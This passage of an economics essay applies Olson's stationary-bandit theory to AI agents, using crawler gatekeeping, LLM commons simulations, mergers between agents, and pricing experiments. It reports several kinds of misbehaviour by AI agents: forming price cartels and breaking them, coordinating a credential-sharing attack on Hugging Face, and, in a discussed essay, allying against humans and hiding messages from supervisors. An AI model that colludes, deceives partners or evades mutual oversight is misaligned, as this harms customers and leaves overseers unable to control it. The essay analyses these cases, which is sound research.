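The closest example of a stationary bandit's restraint is on Solana, a rival to Ethereum. Solana has no built-in public queue, but Jito Labs, a company, ran one for the many validators that used its software. Jito closed the queue in March 2024 because, it said, sandwich attacks were harming Solana's users. It thereby gave up its share of what sandwich bots paid for their places. But Jito also earned fees from other kinds of trading, so it had much more to lose than a single bot if users left.

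However, Jito controlled only its own queue. Validators can see the trades that reach them before anyone else does, and private queues soon appeared that gave selected bots an early look. In June 2024 the Solana Foundation, which supports the network, withdrew its backing from a group of validators for taking part in sandwich attacks. Jito could not stop others from extracting even though it had what Blockworks Research's *Solana's Block Building Wars* calls a "quasi-monopoly" on block building, which lasted until a competitor, Harmonic, challenged it in late 2025.

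### Web crawlers and their gatekeepers

No company has gained control of web crawling, and the load on websites has grown. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and other media had risen by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Bots made up about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. Wikimedia can store the popular pages that people tend to read close to them, but crawlers also read obscure pages, which have to come from its central data centres.

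Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a file, but crawlers can ignore it, and if only one complied, the load on the site would barely fall. Owners have therefore turned to companies that control access to their sites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, announced in July 2025 that it would block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also began testing a system that lets owners charge crawlers for each page.

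This differs from Olson's story because Cloudflare is a service that website owners pay to keep extractors out, not a crawler that defeated the others. Its income depends on having websites to protect, which gives it an encompassing interest in their survival. Thousands of owners still decide for themselves whether to admit, block or charge a crawler. Cloudflare would come closer to being a dominant controller if it set one price for all of them and kept a large part of the money, but owners could then move to another provider.

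A gatekeeper also has to recognise the crawlers it wants to stop. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers as ordinary visitors, which Perplexity disputed. Disguised crawlers make it hard to know whether gatekeepers have reduced the total amount crawlers take or only the part they can identify.

Some extractors are too useful to block. In 2025 Google used the same crawler for its search results and for the AI answers it placed above them. A site owner who blocked it to keep content out of the answers would also have disappeared from the search results and lost the readers they brought. Gatekeepers may therefore block small crawlers and leave the largest in place. That would concentrate extraction without giving anyone control over how much the remaining crawlers take.

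### Agents that submit to a sovereign

Language models can play the parts of Olson's villagers and bandits. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) placed nine agents, all running on the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5, in a simulated world of land and food. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food. Every day it ate one unit of food and could take one action, either farming, trading, robbing another agent or donating, though no agent ever donated.

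The victim of a robbery could resist or submit permanently. If it submitted, the superior could take whatever it liked from the subordinate and was supposed to protect it from everyone else.

In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent came under a single sovereign. This happened on day 21 in the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39 to 4 percent of all actions after the agents came under one sovereign, and farming rose from 48 to 74 percent. With nine agents, robberies fell from about three and a half a day to one every three days.

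These results appear to confirm both of Olson's claims, but the rules made consolidation very likely. An agent that submitted could not withdraw, and it brought all of its subordinates with it. Each submission therefore permanently reduced the number of independent agents by one, so eight submissions had to leave a single ruler. In eastern Congo, by contrast, new rebel groups could form after the state had dealt with old ones.

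The fall in robbery is also weaker evidence of moderation than it seems, because the study measured the number of robberies and not the amounts taken. A sovereign could take everything from each subordinate once a month and still record few robberies. The instructions also told superiors that robbing their own subordinates would bring them no fame, which may have discouraged them from doing it.

Some settings changed the outcome a lot. Agents normally remembered the last 30 events they were involved in. When they remembered only one day, they took more than 90 days on average to unite, and sometimes did not unite at all. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its more probable responses, the agents only robbed and resisted, so a single ruler emerged late or not at all. Using 5 or 15 agents instead of nine made little difference to their behavior.

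Agents with longer memories submit sooner. This may be due more to the prompt than to learning, because the prompt told them to resist unless they had already lost to the same robber many times, and an agent that forgets its defeats cannot follow that instruction. Learning is still a plausible explanation, since agents that remember repeated defeats can work out who is stronger.

The agents may have submitted because it benefited them, or because they were reproducing Thomas Hobbes's argument from their training data and prompts. The paper takes its title from *Leviathan* (1651), in which Hobbes, a philosopher, argued that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. GPT-3.5 was almost certainly trained on many texts about Hobbes, and the prompts repeated his ideas about glory and the fear of violent death.

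An experiment could separate these explanations by changing the payoffs while keeping the story the same. For example, if agents still submitted when the sovereign's protection was worthless, they would not be responding to incentives. The difference matters a great deal for Olson's argument, which is about where self-interest leads. It matters less for predicting what AI agents will do, because agents in real use will also have been trained on Hobbes.

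### Agents that share a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents would show restraint without a ruler. In the fishing version of its simulation, GovSim, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then learn what the others caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

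Five agents that each catch 10 tons a month can continue indefinitely. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 100 tons between them. A sole owner who knew the game would end after 12 months would catch 50 tons a month for 11 months and empty the lake in the last, for a total of 650 tons.

Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested failed almost immediately. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the shared resource for the full 12 months in 53 percent of runs. That rate fell to 33 percent when a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents that were already cooperating. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 percent, which fits Ostrom's view that communication helps people share resources.

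Newer models have not solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models from 2025 and 2026, mostly small or mid-sized, on a similar simulated lake. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. When there was enough for everyone, 52.5 percent of groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. This rose to 75 percent when agents could write and vote on binding laws, although the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

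Laws hardly helped when the lake could no longer feed all five agents. The success rate was zero without laws and 2.5 percent with them, even though expelled agents did not count as having starved. Agents often proposed to expel someone, but then voted against it. Rehm also let one agent pass laws without a vote, which raised the success rate to 15 percent, though this increase could be due to chance. Giving all the agents more time to reason, or giving the group a stock of savings, raised it to 27.5 percent. This suggests that putting one agent in charge was not the most effective remedy, although that agent controlled only the laws and each agent still fished for itself.

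Rehm's results also strengthen the worry about stories and incentives. In a separate test, agents voted on their own removal, and a single sentence of framing moved support from 2.5 to 91 percent. An agent this sensitive to wording is a poor substitute for Olson's bandit, who acts on calculated self-interest.

A leader can help agents coordinate to reduce overfishing without becoming the sole extractor. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Candidates proposed policies, and the winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still chose its own catch in private. Elected leadership increased average survival time by 129 percent and a measure of the group's welfare by 55 percent. The agents most often elected leaders instructed to care about the whole group's reward.

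### A king among the fishermen

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) comes closer to Olson's question by giving one agent much more power than the others. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In one version all four are equal, and in another one is a king, who sees what the three peasants have taken and may then take any amount of the rest. Each agent's payoff in a round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool.

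This gives a king a strong reason for restraint. Suppose the peasants take $27 in total. A king who then takes $33 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120. He earns a payoff of 11 for what he took and 15 for what he left, or 26 in total. If he instead takes the remaining $93, he gets 31 but nothing in later rounds. A king who holds back for 11 rounds and takes everything in the last would get 317.

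Most kings took too much anyway. Across the 11 models Borah tested, the share of runs that survived all 12 rounds was 73 percent lower with a king than with four equals, and 87 percent lower if the king could also lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. GPT-5 agents sustained the pool in every run as equals but in none when one of them was king. Kings played by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, took 96 percent of what remained, and the pool collapsed in every run.

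Borah gave six of the models separate questions that asked them to choose between taking everything at once and a sustainable strategy that yielded more over several rounds. Each answered at least 92 percent of them correctly. The models could identify the more profitable strategy but did not reliably follow it when they had the power to take more. Olson's moderation claim assumes that a ruler who benefits from restraint will exercise it, and many of these agents did not.

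GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, were the most successful kings among the six models. In the runs that reached the end, their kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last. Olson would have expected this from a ruler who knows when his rule will end.

Borah's experiment measures what happens when one of four extractors becomes much stronger. The peasants continue to take from the pool, so it does not compare one extractor with several. A proper test of the moderation claim would let a single agent control the whole catch and compare its choices with those of four independent agents. It would also need to replace the fish stock with people who choose to work less, and so produce less, when agents take too much.

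### Farms that police each other

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether a population of AI agents would keep providing for people who had no control over it. Chassang simulates 100 farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm must trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms close, and another farm's chance of taking one of their places depends on how much it invested.

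OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna makes every decision. It follows a short list of principles for each farm, which Chassang calls a constitution, and revises the list after each round. New farms inherit the constitution of the farm that founded them. A farm that sends half its beer to humans can invest only half as much as one that sends nothing, so selfish constitutions spread.

Farms can read each other's constitutions, so they can resist this by refusing to trade with selfish partners. Chassang compared four starting constitutions, each in ten runs of 100 rounds. Altruists return at least half of their beer to humans and trade with anyone. Enforcers return the same share but refuse partners that do not commit to returning at least 40 percent. Norm enforcers also refuse partners that are not selective about their own trading partners. Pragmatic enforcers apply these restrictions fully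 only when the average farm returns more than 40 percent.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than ordinary enforcers did but hardly any more beer, because they rejected so many trades that total production fell. The humans' share declined over time under all four constitutions, and under the first three it averaged only about 6 percent in the last 20 rounds.

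A simplified version of the model helps explain the decline. Suppose enforcers send half of their beer to humans and refuse to trade with selfish farms. If a third of farms are selfish, an enforcer finds a willing partner two-thirds of the time and invests half its beer. A selfish farm finds one a third of the time but invests all its beer, so both kinds grow equally fast. Once more than a third of farms are selfish, the selfish farms grow faster and take over.

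Random changes to the constitutions will eventually push a population past this point. Recovery is harder, because enforcers have the advantage only when they make up more than two-thirds of the farms. If changes in either direction are rare and equally likely, Chassang's formula implies that even a population of ten farms would consist of enforcers only about 0.2 percent of the time in the long run, and larger populations would do so even less often.

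Pragmatic enforcers avoid much of this disadvantage. In the mathematical model, they behave like selfish farms while they are a minority and begin to share only once they are common enough to sustain it. The population then consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time. The simulation was less encouraging, perhaps because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it.

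Chassang sees early signs of similar dynamics in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. AI agents used an improvised message board to exchange credentials and methods of attack. One agent decided to delegate work and began organising hundreds of others, while another called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. AI agents can evidently come to coordinate under one organiser without a fight. However, these agents seem to have had similar tasks and no proceeds to divide, which would make cooperation easier for them than for rival bandits.

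Having many extractors is dangerous in the farming game for a different reason than in Olson's account. Olson's bandits take too much because each bears only part of the damage, whereas these farms keep too much because those that give less to humans outgrow the rest. A single owner of all the farms would face no such competition and could be generous. But Chassang points out that agents can discipline each other only while production is spread among many of them, so nobody could punish a sole owner by refusing to trade. Olson's stationary bandit also spares his subjects so that they will keep producing, but humans in this game produce nothing, so a sole owner would lose no output by giving them little.

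## Copies, mergers and agreements among agents

Chassang's farms competed even though they all ran on the same language model, so identical software does not make AI agents a single extractor. The number of extractors depends on who decides how much to take and whether they consider the losses each agent's taking causes the others.

### One extractor or a thousand

In the straight-line example, any group of agents that sets its total take to benefit the whole group will stop at 50 percent, as a sole extractor does. The table shows whether four arrangements meet this condition.

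| Arrangement | Who decides | Who gains | Total share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies with one shared goal | All copies, for the same purpose | One party | 50% |
| 1,000 copies, each serving a different client | Each copy, for its own client | 1,000 parties | 99.9% |
| Two different agents with an agreement | Both agents jointly | Two parties | 50% if they keep it, 67% if they don't |
| Two agents merged into one | The merged agent | One party with a combined goal | 50% |

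Copies with a shared goal also need to know how many of them there are. A thousand copies should take 0.05 percent each, for a total of 50 percent. If each believed there were only 500, each would take 0.1 percent, and together they would take everything.

Whether an agent and its copy work toward the same end also depends on how their goal is worded. If the goal is to fill a particular bank account, the copy will work to fill the same account, but if it is to be the one controlling the domain, the copy will want control for itself, making it a rival to the original.

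Agents may also share goals only partly. Suppose each of two extractors values a unit the other collects half as much as a unit it collects itself, perhaps because the companies behind them own shares in each other. Each then takes two-sevenths of output, for a total of 57 percent. That is between the 67 percent that two rivals take and the 50 percent that a single extractor takes.

Evolutionary biologists have applied similar reasoning to parasites. The simplest models predict that parasites will do less harm to a host they share with close relatives, because they have many genes in common. Among nematodes that live on fig wasps, species that pass mainly from a mother wasp to her offspring are less harmful than species that mix in figs shared by several wasps, as the models predict. But the species passed from mother to offspring also depend on the wasp reproducing, which resembles an encompassing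 interest and could explain the pattern by itself. The prediction fails for some bacteria. Related bacteria share the molecules they release to collect iron from the host, so they grow better together and do more harm, while unrelated strains sometimes poison each other and leave the host better off. Copies of an AI agent could likewise extract more than unrelated agents would if extraction requires cooperation.

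### Why empires stop growing

Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, asks why the ancient Egyptians did not rule the world. Conquered land pays for more troops, who can conquer more land, so an empire ought to keep growing. He answers that a pharaoh has to rely on generals, who may decide to become pharaoh instead, and on officials, who may keep the taxes they collect.

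Suppose a distant province yields 10 units of tax and costs 4 to garrison. If the money passes through three layers of officials and each layer keeps 30 percent of what it receives, only 3.4 units reach the ruler. That is less than the garrison costs, so he does better to leave the province alone. If the officials passed on everything, he would gain 6 units by holding it.

An AI system could send a copy of itself instead of a general and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge thinks this might remove the main limit on the size of empires, and compares the change to the evolution of animals from single cells. That would make the consolidation claim much stronger, because a winner could govern everything it won.

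But copies may not stay alike. Millidge warns of "mind cancer", in which some members of a group of cooperating minds start to reproduce for their own benefit. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing this in a given year, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If that copy doubled its numbers every month, the group would face more than a thousand rivals after ten months.

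A copy sent to another star would have to act for years without instructions, so Millidge expects an AI system to expand only as far as it can trust its successors to keep its values. On Earth, messages take a fraction of a second, so copies are more likely to grow apart because they work for different people and accumulate different memories than because of distance.

### Gans's argument for self-restraint

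The economist Joshua Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that an AI system might avoid seizing power because it could not control the agents it would need to create. He starts with a "jungle" economy, in which the stronger can take everything from the weaker. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips begins with no power but can spend resources to gain some. If each increase in power yields more resources than it took to gain, the system will continue until it controls all resources.

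Gans also assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by employing other AI systems with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires a system that specialises in accumulating power. The paperclip maker would therefore have to switch on another system whose goal is power before it could seize the world's metal.

This puts the paperclip maker in the same position as people considering building a paperclip maker. In Gans's model, a creator loses control if its creation has different interests, is stronger than the creator, and wants more resources than the creator and everyone weaker than the creator hold. A power-seeking system would meet all these conditions and take the paperclip maker's metal too. The paperclip maker foresees this and leaves the power-seeking system switched off, since making some paperclips is better than making none. It will still use research systems,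 which have no power to rob it, and get its metal by trading with people.

Thompson sets this argument aside in a footnote to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* by assuming that an ASI is strong enough to control any agent it creates. This rejects Gans's condition that the creation is stronger than its creator, but Thompson does not dispute that an ASI might need specialists.

Copying removes a different condition, because a copy that shares its creator's goal has no conflict with it and is therefore safe to make. But under Gans's premises, a copy wouldn't help the creator gain power, since it would be no better at this than the original. Gans and Millidge therefore disagree mainly about whether a general-purpose agent can do the general's job. Current AI agents are evidence for Millidge's view, because developers can get the same language model to do very different jobs by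 changing its instructions.

Gans considers two ways around his argument. First, the paperclip maker could design a specialist whose goal is to hand over whatever it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had seized enough, so it would keep using resources to gain more power. Second, a single system might become more powerful while keeping its original goal, so it would not need a specialist. Gans leaves open whether this is possible, and accepts that the danger returns if it is.

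Even if Gans is right, many AI agents could still extract a lot. His paperclip maker is harmless because it starts with no power, but a trading bot can take money from customers without creating anything stronger than itself. His argument gives each such bot a reason to stay small, and many small extractors take more in total than one large one.

### Copies as new rivals

Copying also makes a monopoly harder to keep, because an operator whose agent loses a fight can restart it from a backup.

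When copies are cheaper to run, more newcomers can also enter. In the straight-line example, if each agent costs 1 unit per period to run, nine can survive and together they take 90 percent. If the cost falls to 0.01 units, 99 can survive and together they take 99 percent.

A sole extractor therefore has to keep newcomers out. If it takes 50 percent, a newcomer does best by taking another 25 percent, which cuts output from 50 to 25 and halves the original extractor's income. A company that controls who can log in to an exchange may be able to block newcomers, but an agent that has only defeated its previous rivals cannot.

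### Merging two goals

Millidge suggests that AI systems might merge instead of trading with each other. The merged system could pursue a weighted sum of the original goals, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Andrew Critch. If one system wants paperclips and the other wants staples, the merged system would maximise

w × (value of paperclips) + (1 − w) × (value of staples),

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Millidge compares these weights to equity, because more powerful parties get a larger stake in the goals of the merged mind.

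Giving one system's goal 60 percent of the weight in a merger does not guarantee that goal 60 percent of the resources. Suppose the same metal can make equal numbers of paperclips or staples, and each additional one is always worth as much as the last. If paperclips have 60 percent of the weight, the merged system will make only paperclips, and the system whose goal was staples will get nothing from the merger. The merged system will make some of each if additional paperclips and staples become less valuable as their numbers grow. For example, if value rises with the logarithm of the number made, it will divide the metal 60 to 40. If value does not diminish, the original systems would need to agree on how to divide the metal itself.

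Power affects the weights because each side can refuse to merge. Suppose two extractors could fight over a domain that yields 25 units, and the stronger has a 67 percent chance of winning. Each side uses up 5 units by fighting. On average, the stronger side would end up with 11.7 units from a fight and the weaker with 3.3. The stronger side can credibly threaten to fight, because it would get only 11.1 units by sharing the domain without an agreement.

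Merging saves the 10 units that the two sides would spend on fighting. If they split this saving equally, the stronger side gets 16.7 units and the weaker side 8.3. The weaker side's share is a third of the total, which matches its chance of winning a fight. One extractor then controls the domain without a fight, but the terms depend on how a fight would probably have gone.

The people living in the domain have little reason to care about these weights if both goals require the same metal, because the merged system will take 50 percent either way. The weights would matter a great deal to them if one of the parties valued their welfare. With logarithmic values, a weight of only 0.1 on human welfare would lead the merged system to devote a tenth of its resources to human welfare.

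Each side must be able to verify the merged goal before giving up its independence. If the merged goal gives no weight to the weaker side's goal, that side gets nothing, whereas a fight would have given it 3.3 units on average. It should therefore merge only if it is at least 40 percent confident that the terms are genuine. The stronger side has more to lose, so it should be at least 70 percent confident. Both also need to know that nobody can change the weights afterwards.

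According to the online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, superintelligent systems could learn to specify their own goals exactly, then build a successor with a weighted sum of those goals and give it all their resources. The essay acknowledges that each system might try to tamper with the successor in its own favour, and suggests that cryptography might let them approve it only if it had the agreed values.

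Current AI systems cannot offer each other this assurance. Developers can combine two neural networks by averaging their weights, but they cannot determine the merged network's goal by inspecting it. Thompson notes that designers cannot reliably tell when or why even rudimentary systems will pursue certain subgoals. Mergers between the companies that run AI agents are much more practical, because accountants can inspect both companies and courts can enforce the terms.

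A merger may also be temporary. Millidge compares such mergers to slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then separate. If the members of a merged extractor expected to separate soon, each would have a reason to take what it could before then.

### Agreements and the temptation to cheat

Two extractors can also remain separate and agree on a limit. In the straight-line example, each gets 12.5 units per period if they agree to take 25 percent each, compared with 11.1 without an agreement.

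But as long as one agent keeps to 25 percent, the other gains by taking more. Its best choice is half of the remaining 75 percent, or 37.5 percent. Output then falls to 37.5 units, of which the agent that cheats gets 14.1 and the one that kept to 25 percent gets 9.4.

Suppose that after one breach they never cooperate again. The cheat gets 14.1 units once and 11.1 in every later period. If δ is the discount factor, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

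12.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 14.1 + 11.1 × δ/(1 − δ).

This requires δ to be at least 0.53. If a breach takes four periods to discover, the cheater gets 14.1 units in each of them, and δ must be at least 0.85.

Larger groups also need more patience to sustain an agreement. Ten extractors would each get 2.5 units under an agreement and 0.83 without one, but a cheater would get 7.6 in the first period, so the agreement holds only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.75. The members also have to keep newcomers out or persuade them to join.

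Extractors that can read each other's code could keep an agreement without being patient. Suppose two extractors can each inspect the program that sets the other's take, and both use a program that takes 25 percent if the other program is identical and a third otherwise. Neither can gain by switching to a greedier program, because the other would respond in the same period. Each gets 12.5 units by keeping the agreement and at most 11.1 by switching, so even an extractor that cares nothing about the future would keep it.

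This works only if the program on display is the one that sets the take and its owner cannot replace it right afterwards. Language models are also much harder to read than a short program. Agents could show each other their written reasoning, but it may not match what they do. Tran and Yu (2026) found in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Readable reasoning could also help regulators, who might see a conspiracy forming before it affected anyone.

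### AI agents that set prices

Pricing experiments test whether AI agents can coordinate without a common owner. Sellers take more from their customers when they keep prices above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers have no explicit agreement.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether copies of one model would compete when they worked for different firms. Four agents each set the price of one product, which cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopolist that owned all four firms would have charged 2.05. Lee instructed each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation. The agents could not communicate, but they saw all prices from the previous 20 rounds. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds with each combination of models, using inexpensive models with little or no reasoning.

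Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 raised their profits 79 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 72 percent and four copies of a DeepSeek model 24 percent. Copies of GPT-5 Nano charged an average price of 2.62 but gained nothing on average, because many of their customers stopped buying.

The Claude agents coordinated partly by all starting at a price of 2.50, and the Gemini agents partly by all starting at 3.00. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the agents stayed at 3.00 and each earned less than half the competitive profit, though they described this as a stable cooperative outcome. Copies can thus agree on a price without being told to, and that price can be higher than a monopolist would charge, which hurts both the copies and their customers.

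Mixing different models did not reliably increase competition. Two Claude and two Gemini agents got 92 percent of the way to monopoly profits, further than either model got with only copies of itself. Markets with one agent from each of the four models got only 2 percent of the way. In mixed markets, the models that kept prices highest did not earn the most. Gemini agents generally earned less than competing Claude and DeepSeek agents because those agents charged slightly less and attracted more customers.

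A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. Fear of retaliation could deter such a cut, but after the first 30 rounds Claude and Gemini agents cut their own prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

Tran and Yu tested for retaliation directly. They copied a running market with two sellers, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, and compared the rival's response with its behavior in the original market. Only one of the nine prompted language models they tested in the pricing game retaliated.

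They also trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. When the rival always copied the model's last price, the model learned to keep prices high but did not respond to cuts. When the rival undercut it, the model often learned to match the cuts. Pairs of copies trained in either way could earn almost the full monopoly profit, but only those trained against the undercutting rival could enforce high prices. This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs and did not make small cuts unprofitable. High profits therefore do not show that an agreement is stable. A firm whose rivals keep prices high without responding to cuts could gain by switching to an agent that undercuts them.

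Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined how patience affects collusion. They used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and told them how far ahead to maximise profits. Two patient agents raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level, while two short-sighted ones hardly raised them. Prices were 10 percent above that level with one agent of each kind, and 7 percent above it with two agents that had unequal access to data about past prices.

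Adding sellers eventually weakened collusion. Prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. This fits the cartel arithmetic, except for the increase at three. But Lee's four Claude agents charged 1.91 on average, more than 40 percent above the competitive price, so the number of sellers matters less than which model they use and how the market works.

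Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee describes research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Keppo and colleagues say their results on unequal data support the theory behind the US government's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. If a software provider effectively set the rents for a whole city, it could be the dominant controller even though the landlords were separate clients.

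### Agents that talk, and break their promises

Agents that can communicate sometimes form cartels without being told to. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents with a shared channel raised prices step by step, as one tested a higher price and the others followed. In another experiment, the agents agreed from the start to fix prices.

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has observed similar behaviour in simulations where agents run competing vending machines. Futurism reported that Claude formed a cartel in one such test and the price of bottled water rose to $3. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

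Agents also break these agreements. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a test in which each agent paid $1.50 for a drink. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If three machines were equally popular and all their customers switched to the cheapest, Sol would give up one cent per drink and sell three times as many. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, though this does not prove that it won by cheating.

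The evidence on whether telling agents not to collude works is mixed. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that agents colluded tacitly even when their instructions prohibited it. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not. But the GPT-5-mini agents that Keppo and colleagues tested did respond to instructions not to collude.

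### Would AI systems ally against people?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems would probably cooperate against people even if their goals conflicted with one another as well as with human goals. That would be a problem for a plan some people hope will control advanced AI systems, which is to have them supervise each other because systems with conflicting goals might have little reason to cover for each other.

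Such systems could inspect each other's code and build a successor that would divide the gains. People could join this agreement only if they knew how to specify their values and check that the successor had them. The essay also suggests that very good reasoners would think so similarly that each could predict the others' choices and cooperate without communicating. If they did communicate, they might hide their messages in ordinary text.

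However, the essay relies mainly on the simpler claim that parties who can negotiate quickly and often tend to reach agreements at the expense of those who cannot. Its example is a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The tribe talks to each power only occasionally, while the powers talk to each other all the time, discover what the tribe is doing, and find it more profitable to cooperate against it.

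A reader objected that real colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that local peoples often chose a side. The reader argued that the choice mattered, because the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The essay's author replied by asking how often playing both sides had left the colonised better off. The history seems to undermine the essay's prediction of an alliance, but it isn't very reassuring for people, because the colonised often lost even when the colonisers were divided.

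The same reader expected AI systems that are partly aligned with human interests to form a natural coalition around those interests. Systems with other goals might then form a rival coalition, but only out of necessity. This depends on having enough partly aligned systems to matter, whereas the essay assumes there are none.

Another reader suggested running AI systems without memory. A system might assess a hospital patient's treatment, forget it, and then check the safety of a building, without knowing who had sent either request or whether anyone was watching. It would have little opportunity to conspire. This could work well for separate questions, but AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps usually need to remember what they have done.

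The vending-machine tests suggest that current agents would have difficulty forming an alliance. The tested agents could communicate freely and had an obvious common interest, but they still cheated each other for small gains. A rebellion against people would require more trust, since a member betrayed at the decisive moment might have no later chance to punish the traitor. But the tested agents could not verify each other's intentions. If future systems could, the cheating in these tests would be a poor guide to how they would behave.

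The allies in the essay want to get rid of people and divide the resources, so they have no encompassing interest in human output, and the restraint Olson describes would not apply to them.

### Limits that help people and limits that trap them

An agreement can reduce extraction even if no one controls the whole domain. If the three agents in the bicycle purchase agreed on a combined limit of 50 percent instead of taking 75 percent, the buyer would be as well off as under a single extractor, and the agents would earn more than before.

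Agreement has the opposite effect when extractors compete for users who can leave. Two rival assistants would undercut each other until they took almost nothing, but if they agreed not to, each could take 50 percent. Users could still switch assistants but would gain nothing.

Harmful agreements of this kind should be harder for large groups to keep. If ten assistants all take 50 percent, each gets 2.5 units. One that takes slightly less can win every user and get almost 25, after which renewed competition leaves all of them with almost nothing. To resist undercutting each other, the ten assistants need a discount factor of at least 0.9, while ten extractors that share the same users need only 0.75 to keep their agreement. For two assistants the figure is 0.5, and for two extractors it is 0.53. A large population of calculating agents could therefore find it easier to keep an agreement to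 limit extraction than one to keep users' rates high. But this may not protect the customers of agents like Lee's, which kept prices high without much threat of punishment.

The companies that make the models still compete hard. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent as customers switched to cheaper Chinese models.

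How an agreement affects customers depends largely on whether it sets a maximum or a minimum. Companies that promise to take no more than 20 percent in commissions can still take less to attract users. The vending machine agreement set a minimum price, so customers benefited when Sol broke it.

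## Retraining, replacement and who keeps the proceeds

The money GPT-5.6 Sol made by undercutting its partners went to a simulated business, and before the next test OpenAI could have trained the model to honour its agreements. Olson's bandit owns what he takes, and nobody can rewrite his aims. He takes less today because he will own the later proceeds and still want them. An AI agent may lack both reasons for restraint, since the later proceeds may go to someone else and retraining may change what it wants.

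### Where the money goes

An agent that extracts from an exchange's customers could be serving a goal of its own, like Thompson's paperclip maker. The relevant horizon is then how long the agent expects to keep collecting for that goal, and its stake is the share of the customers' output that it can use. This case is the closest to Olson's, but most current agents use accounts that belong to somebody else.

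If the gain goes to the operator, the person or firm that runs the agent, the operator's horizon matters instead. An operator can change models every few months and still expect to collect from the same customers in ten years, so a short-lived model can work for a patient bandit. But a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's profit may tell the agent to take all it can by the end of the quarter, even if the firm would lose as a result.

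The developer that trained the model may have a wider stake than any operator. Suppose ten operators run its agents on the exchange and pay it 20 percent of what they extract. In the straight-line example, they take 8.3 units between them, so the developer gets about 1.7. If the developer trained all the agents to respect a combined limit of 50 percent, the operators would take 25 units and it would get 5. But each operator could gain by switching to a developer that set no limit. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee has less reason to care about total extraction, since its income depends on how many operators subscribe.

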